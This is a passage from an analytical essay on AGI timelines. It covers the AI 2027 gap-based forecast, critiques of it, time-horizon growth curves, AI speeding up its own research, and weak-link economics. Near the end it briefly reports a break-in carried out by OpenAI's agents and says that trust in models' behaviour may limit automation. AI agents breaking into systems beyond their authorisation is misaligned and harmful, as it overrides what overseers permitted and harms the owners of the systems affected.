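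It doesn't cover the work of Waymo's remote staff. Advising a stopped car is cognitive work done on a computer. It involves no steering, and the car is waiting, so a large model in a data centre could do it. Anyone who believes general intelligence has already arrived, as Andreessen does, needs to explain why Waymo still employs people for this. Part of the answer may be that the company has little to gain from replacing 70 people on duty, just as the Postal Service had little to gain from reading the last 1% of addresses. Senators who object to operators in the Philippines might also object to having none. If Waymo did hand the job to a general model and kept its safety record, the argument from robotaxis would lose most of its remaining force.

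### Which causes carry over

In the table, a cause carries over fully if it slows nearly all cognitive work the way it slowed driving, and partly if it slows only some kinds. None carries over fully. The last column separates delays in building a capable system from delays in relying on one.

| Cause of delay in driving | Carries over to cognition? | Kinds of work it affects | What it delays |
|---|---|---|---|
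| Building perception and common sense | Partly | Design, video and other visual work; jobs that depend on one employer's unwritten habits | Building |
| Errors that nobody can undo | Partly | Medicine, payments, security and live databases; hardly at all drafts, analysis or mathematics | Mostly relying |
| Learning only from use in the field | Partly | Negotiation, management and other work with slow results; not work that a program can score | Both |
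| A model small enough for a car | Hardly at all | Live conversation and control of machines | Building |
| A vehicle and sensors for every copy | Not at all | None, though computing costs take its place | Relying |
| Law, insurance and public acceptance | Partly | Licensed professions and jobs with political protection | Relying |

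## From remaining work to remaining time

Even if most of the work of reaching general intelligence remains, less than half of the time may remain, because companies put more work into AI every year. Suppose each nine of reliability takes twice as much work as the one before, and a company doubles the work it does each year. If the first nine takes a year, so does each later one. The fifth nine then takes 52% of the work for the first five nines but only 20% of the time.

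More generally, if each nine takes c times as much work as the last, and yearly effort grows g-fold each year, each nine eventually takes

ln c ÷ ln g

years. The table assumes that the first nine takes one unit of work and that the company does one unit in its first year.

| Cost of each nine | Years for five nines, constant effort | Years for five nines, effort doubling yearly | Time for the fifth nine, effort doubling yearly |
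|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the one before | 5 | 2.5 | 3 months |
| Twice the one before | 31 | 5 | 1 year |
| Ten times the one before | 11,111 | 13.4 | 3.3 years |

These figures depend on effort continuing to grow. If effort in the middle row stops growing after the third year, the fourth nine takes two years and the fifth takes four, so the whole job takes nine years instead of five. Forecasters who expect general intelligence soon also expect growth to slow. In one 2025 forecast, described below, computing grows half as fast from 2029 because training costs would be hard to keep raising at the same rate. The last gaps will therefore take many years only if the work each nine requires rises much faster than effort, or if growth in effort slows before the work is done.

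Work on automatic driving was also spread unevenly over time. Google and Waymo did nearly all of their spending in the last 12 of the 40 years since the first automatic drives.

### A forecast that lists the gaps

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a company fully automates its coding early in 2027 and reaches superintelligence within the year. One of the forecasts behind it, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), estimates how long each of the last gaps will take to close and when a company will have a superhuman coder. A superhuman coder is defined as an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, 30 times faster, and cheaply enough to run 30 copies for every engineer on staff. This is narrower than general intelligence because it covers only coding, but it is far above human level in that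 domain.

Lifland and Jurkovic's "benchmarks and gaps" method starts with RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks on which METR compared agents with 61 experts. They first estimated when AI would saturate five of the seven tasks, which they took to mean scoring about as well as the best person could in eight hours. They then listed what such a system would still lack. Each gap has a harder milestone than the one before, so the system must cross them in order. The table gives their median estimates and those of professional forecasters at the company FutureSearch, in months of progress at the 2024 pace.

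| Gap | What the system must be able to do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Month-long software projects with clear instructions and tests, 80% of the time | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Engineering complexity | The same in codebases of more than 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Feedback loops | The same without tests, from a vague description | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects | Several projects that depend on one another | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
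| Specialisation | The actual projects of an AI company | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | The same 30 times faster, with 30 agents per engineer | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Other | Whatever the list has missed | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The simulation then shortens the calendar time, because better AI would speed up the research. The median arrival of a superhuman coder was 2028 with Lifland's estimates, 2027 with Jurkovic's and 2032 with FutureSearch's. The intervals were very wide, and Lifland's ran from 2025 to after 2050. When the forecasters also considered factors outside the model, their medians moved to 2030, 2028 and 2033. In *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, FutureSearch endorsed the method because it starts from data and lets forecasters estimate each gap separately.

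Lifland and Jurkovic had better data for the time horizon gap and the cost and speed gap than for the other five. Lifland's total and FutureSearch's differ by about one month on those two gaps and by 31 months on the rest. Nearly all of the forecasters' disagreement was therefore about gaps they had to estimate by judgement rather than by extrapolating a trend.

The largest of those gaps is working without feedback, the same weakness that agents showed on research with no answer key. According to FutureSearch, agents on RE-Bench consulted the scoring program 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with 3.4 times for human experts. An agent that relies this much on a score may do far worse without one. Jurkovic found in METR's data that agents took 7 to 15 months longer to reach the same success on messy tasks as on tidy ones. Lifland multiplied three guessed ranges, using a language model to combine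 them, and got an interval from under one month to 45 months. He noted that he and others had repeatedly been surprised both by fast progress on easily scored tasks and by how little it changed real work.

### What critics said and what the authors changed

The most thorough criticism came from titotal (2025), a computational physicist who blogs under that name. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* showed that the benchmark half of the method hardly affected the result. Lifland and Jurkovic had fitted a curve to RE-Bench scores, but the simulation ran on ranges that the forecasters typed in instead. The curve also depended on a guess that scores would level off at about 2.0, well above the best human. When titotal let the data determine the limit, the curve implied that AI had almost stopped improving. Lifland replied that the curve had informed the typed-in ranges, and titotal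 conceded that a table in the write-up stated them.

The criticism of the gaps was harder to answer, because the durations are guesses about a technology that doesn't exist yet and nobody can check them. *Comments on AI 2027*, a discussion of the scenario, contains the related objection that people are bad at working out which abilities a job requires, so they discover new gaps after closing the ones on their list. The reply there was that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from general intelligence, although people once thought chess would require it. An "other" row allows for gaps missing from the list, and FutureSearch gave that row nearly a fifth of its total. But the row's only milestone is the arrival of a superhuman coder, so it can't show whether progress is on schedule.

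Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, thanked titotal, paid a $500 bounty for finding the errors and still thought superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. Before the criticism appeared, Lifland had already revised the model, partly to account for diminishing returns to research, and his median for this method had moved from December 2028 to March 2030. In December 2025 the authors also admitted that a bug had exaggerated how much AI would help before the superhuman coder arrived, making the date about nine months too early.

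That month AI Futures Project replaced both methods with its *AI Futures Model* (2025), which no longer lists separate gaps. It extrapolates METR's time horizons and simulates how automation, computing and staff affect the pace of research. The new median date for a superhuman coder was about five years later than in the simpler of the two old models. The group attributed about two of those years to expecting less help from AI along the way, one to slower growth of computing and staff, one to the computing that experiments use up, and one to other estimates. It said that improving the model had changed its views more than any new evidence about AI.

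New evidence then moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, and they later raised this to about 75%. If that pace continued, a company would have an automated coder by mid-2027.

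The explicit forecast overestimated the pace of progress, but by much less than most other forecasts underestimated it. When Todd scored 18 months of predictions, superforecasters had underestimated progress the most. AI company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, and the progress they expected in six months typically took six to 18 months.

### Karpathy's decade

Karpathy reached his ten years very differently, by averaging his experience of the field without giving durations for the missing abilities. He told Patel that he had lived through two or three major changes of direction in about 15 years and expected more. At that rate, a decade would bring one or two.

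He also thought researchers had tried several times to build agents too early. From about 2013 many trained programs on Atari games, which he considered a misstep. At OpenAI he worked on an agent that used a keyboard and mouse to operate web pages. It failed because a program that presses keys at random almost never earns a reward to learn from. Agents that do this work today start from a language model, which nobody had at the time. In October 2025 he suspected agents still lacked some prerequisites. For example, he thought they relied too heavily on memorised knowledge and so did badly at anything unlike internet text.

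This is a better argument than his average, because it explains why a demonstration can come years before the method that makes it useful. But it doesn't show how many parts are missing. By February 2026, according to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work*, he was saying that agents had barely worked before December and had been reliable since. One had built him a video-analysis dashboard in 30 minutes, a job that would have taken a weekend three months earlier. In October 2026 he described a small group of professionals as "experiencing the vertigo of the curve going vertical" (quoted in Business Today). In these statements he withdraws his verdict on agents but gives no new date for AGI.

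Wiblin describes Karpathy's reversal as part of a wider swing. Many experts lengthened their forecasts during 2025, and by the time Wiblin had published a video explaining why, opinion had moved back toward earlier dates. Forecasts that change this much within a year are weak evidence for any particular date, including an early one.

### Whether long horizons get easier to extend

The forecast date in models like Lifland and Jurkovic's depends heavily on whether each doubling of the time horizon takes as long as the last. They gave a 40% to 45% probability to faster-than-exponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Their main reason is that making an already long task longer may require few new skills. Someone who can manage a one-month project can probably manage a two-month one, whereas going from an hour's work to a week's takes planning, organisation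 and the ability to recover from mistakes.

If the first doubling takes T months, infinitely many doublings take

T × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 10T

months in total. With their starting value of 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, around the end of 2028. titotal pointed out that this date doesn't depend on how capable AI is at the start. A Reddit user reran the simulation with an initial horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, and the most likely arrival date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026.

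The choice of curve also affects how much other disagreements matter. Jurkovic thought that a superhuman coder needed a horizon of about 1.5 months of work, and Lifland thought ten years. Starting from a horizon of 15 minutes, an exponential curve reaches the first in 45 months and the second in 73. The faster curve reaches them in 29 and 37 months, which narrows the gap between the two forecasters from 28 months to 8. These figures don't account for cost or for AI's help with research.

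Three arguments support faster growth. People seem to find long tasks easier to extend, horizons doubled about twice as fast from 2024 as over the whole period from 2019, and an AI that outperformed people at tasks of every length might have no finite horizon at all. titotal questioned all three. Tutorials and examples are much more plentiful for short tasks than for year-long tasks, which matters for systems that learn from text. The recent speed-up could be a one-time gain from training models to act as agents. An infinite horizon, taken literally, means completing tasks that would take a person forever. Lifland and Jurkovic had themselves doubted whether METR's measure could ever reach infinity.

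METR's data from early 2025 had only 11 points, too few to settle the question. titotal fitted two different curves to them about equally well. One implied an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. In reply, *Analyzing a Critique of the AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* argued that titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data. That may be a fair defense of the forecasters, but it gives no reason to prefer either curve.

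The evidence since then is mixed. If horizons were doubling every 4.5 months in March 2025 and each doubling took 10% less time than the last, the doubling time would have been about three months by May 2026, when METR's chart showed about four. The difference is too small to mean much, since the best models were by then at the limit of METR's test. Nguyen and Fithian's difficulty estimates count against the claim, because they imply that horizons became harder to extend beyond about 30 minutes. OpenAI's internal data support it a little, since doubling the length of a task lowered the agents' success less than a constant failure rate would predict.

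Kokotajlo prefers the faster curve on theoretical grounds, but he doubted that the data showed it. Progress on other benchmarks had also sped up, and he knew of no reason for those to grow faster than exponentially. He thought the speedup more likely came from companies starting to spend heavily on training by trial and error in 2024, and that they couldn't keep raising that spending at the same rate. With a plain exponential and his other estimates unchanged, his model put the automated coder in 2034, five years later than with the faster curve. With an exponential that doubles every four months, the date was 2030. If the last stretch of long tasks is easy, that may save several years, but nobody has yet shown that it is.

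### Whether AI can close its own gaps

Lifland and Jurkovic's forecast also assumes that AI speeds up the research that improves it. The AI Futures Project focused its August 2026 update on this speedup, partly because people disagree strongly about how much faster than exponentially time horizons will grow, and the answer can greatly change the forecast. The update's preferred measure is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the excess over 1 doubled every five months, and that a company would have an automated coder when uplift reached 20. On these estimates, the excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so a company would have an automated coder in spring 2028.

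The calculation is simple, but its starting point is uncertain. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees, surveyed in April 2026, put their own uplift at about 4 on average. If the true figure were 1.04 and everything else stayed the same, the automated coder would arrive in 2030 instead of 2028. Kokotajlo noted that the employees probably overestimate their uplift, but that their estimates would still show its growth rate if the bias stayed constant.

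Faster coding doesn't speed up AI progress by the same factor, because experiments still need computing power. Lifland and Jurkovic guessed that making researchers 50% more productive would speed up improvements in algorithms by only about 15%. They attributed half of all AI progress to algorithms and half to computing power, so overall progress would speed up by 7% or 8%. On those figures, AI would need to help with much more than coding to shorten the remaining time noticeably.

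Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The company's own models made the ratings. It has found no sustained twofold speed-up. Also in September, Naam interpreted OpenAI's data on real research tasks as flat. That interpretation fits poorly with OpenAI's November figures, in which its agents' success without help rose sharply between March and October, though part of the rise may reflect what researchers chose to delegate. These figures show AI doing a rapidly growing share of the work, but they don't yet show research moving much faster.

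### When the last tasks limit everything else

Economists have a standard explanation for how both can be true. In a weak-link model, also called an O-ring model after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, every step has to go well for the product to be worth much. If a product needs all 20 of its parts to work, and each works 99% of the time, the product works 82% of the time. If one of those parts works only half the time, the product works 41% of the time, and perfecting the other 19 would raise that only to 50%.

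The same logic applies to speed. If AI speeds up a share s of a job by a factor k and people do the rest at their old pace, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s/k).

Even if AI did its share instantly, automating half of the work would only double the speed, automating 90% would raise it tenfold, and automating 99% would raise it a hundredfold. By the same arithmetic, doing 26% of Anthropic's research instantly would speed up the whole by at most 35%, so it is not surprising that the speed hasn't doubled. This bound is rough, because AI also helps people with the work they lead, and the tasks AI leads may still need people.

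Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, and downloads did not rise to match. If coding became 2.8 times as fast and the other work took as long as before, a 30% gain in releases would imply that coding was a little over a third of the work of a release. The rest would be deciding what to build, testing it and persuading people to use it. But some of the extra code may have been worth little, which would produce the same numbers.

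Checking AI agents' work is probably the step most likely to cause delays. Karpathy has warned that people can't keep pace with what thousands of agents produce, and said in October that investigators were still doing the "archeology" of a break-in that OpenAI's agents had carried out months earlier. Brendan Halstead, who co-wrote the August update, raised the possibility that the bottleneck for automated coding could be whether companies can trust their models' output and behavior. If trust improves more slowly than technical skill, the growth in uplift would slow. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra shows how that could happen.

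The update's model has a parameter for the shape of this last stretch. At one setting, which is close to the last-mile claim, hard coding tasks form a long tail, so AI can do most coding tasks long before it can do all of them. At the other, automation comes almost all at once. The model sets this shape separately from the growth rate of uplift. That growth rate determines how capable AI must be to do every coding task, and therefore when the automated coder arrives.

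Weak links also mean that modest effects on releases or on most people's work don't show that the remaining time is long. Under the formula, going from 50% to 90% automation makes output five times larger, and going from 90% to 99% makes it ten times larger again. The gains are concentrated at the end, so one would expect modest effects shortly before the last tasks are automated as well as decades before.

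### What a long remainder does to a head start

If most of the work toward general intelligence is still ahead, language models' large lead over rival approaches is a much weaker reason to expect them to get there first. Suppose five nines are needed, each takes twice as much work as the one before, and spending doubles every year. After two years the leading approach has two nines but has done only 3 of the 31 units of work. If a rival then starts from nothing and spends as much each year as the leader, the leader finishes at the end of the fifth year and the rival about five weeks later. If each nine takes the rival half as much work, it finishes about nine months before the leader.

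A rival is unlikely to match the leader's spending, though, because investors fund results they can see. With a tenth of the leader's budget and the same cost per nine, it would finish more than three years behind. The head start therefore matters mainly because it attracts money, and that advantage lasts longer when more work remains.

The calculation also treats the two approaches as separate, which they may not be. Karpathy's keyboard-and-mouse agent failed as a rival to language models but succeeded once researchers built it on top of one. If continual learning is the missing ability, the companies that already have strong models, large computers and millions of users are well placed to add it, even if someone else has the idea. A rival would keep its advantage only if its method couldn't be combined with a language model, which might be true of the brain-like learning that Byrnes expects.

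Kokotajlo thinks the most plausible limits of current systems are in continual learning and learning from less data. But he thinks scaled-up versions of those systems might automate AI research without either ability, and that new approaches would then follow quickly. In that case language models would automate the research, but the first system with general intelligence might work quite differently from them.
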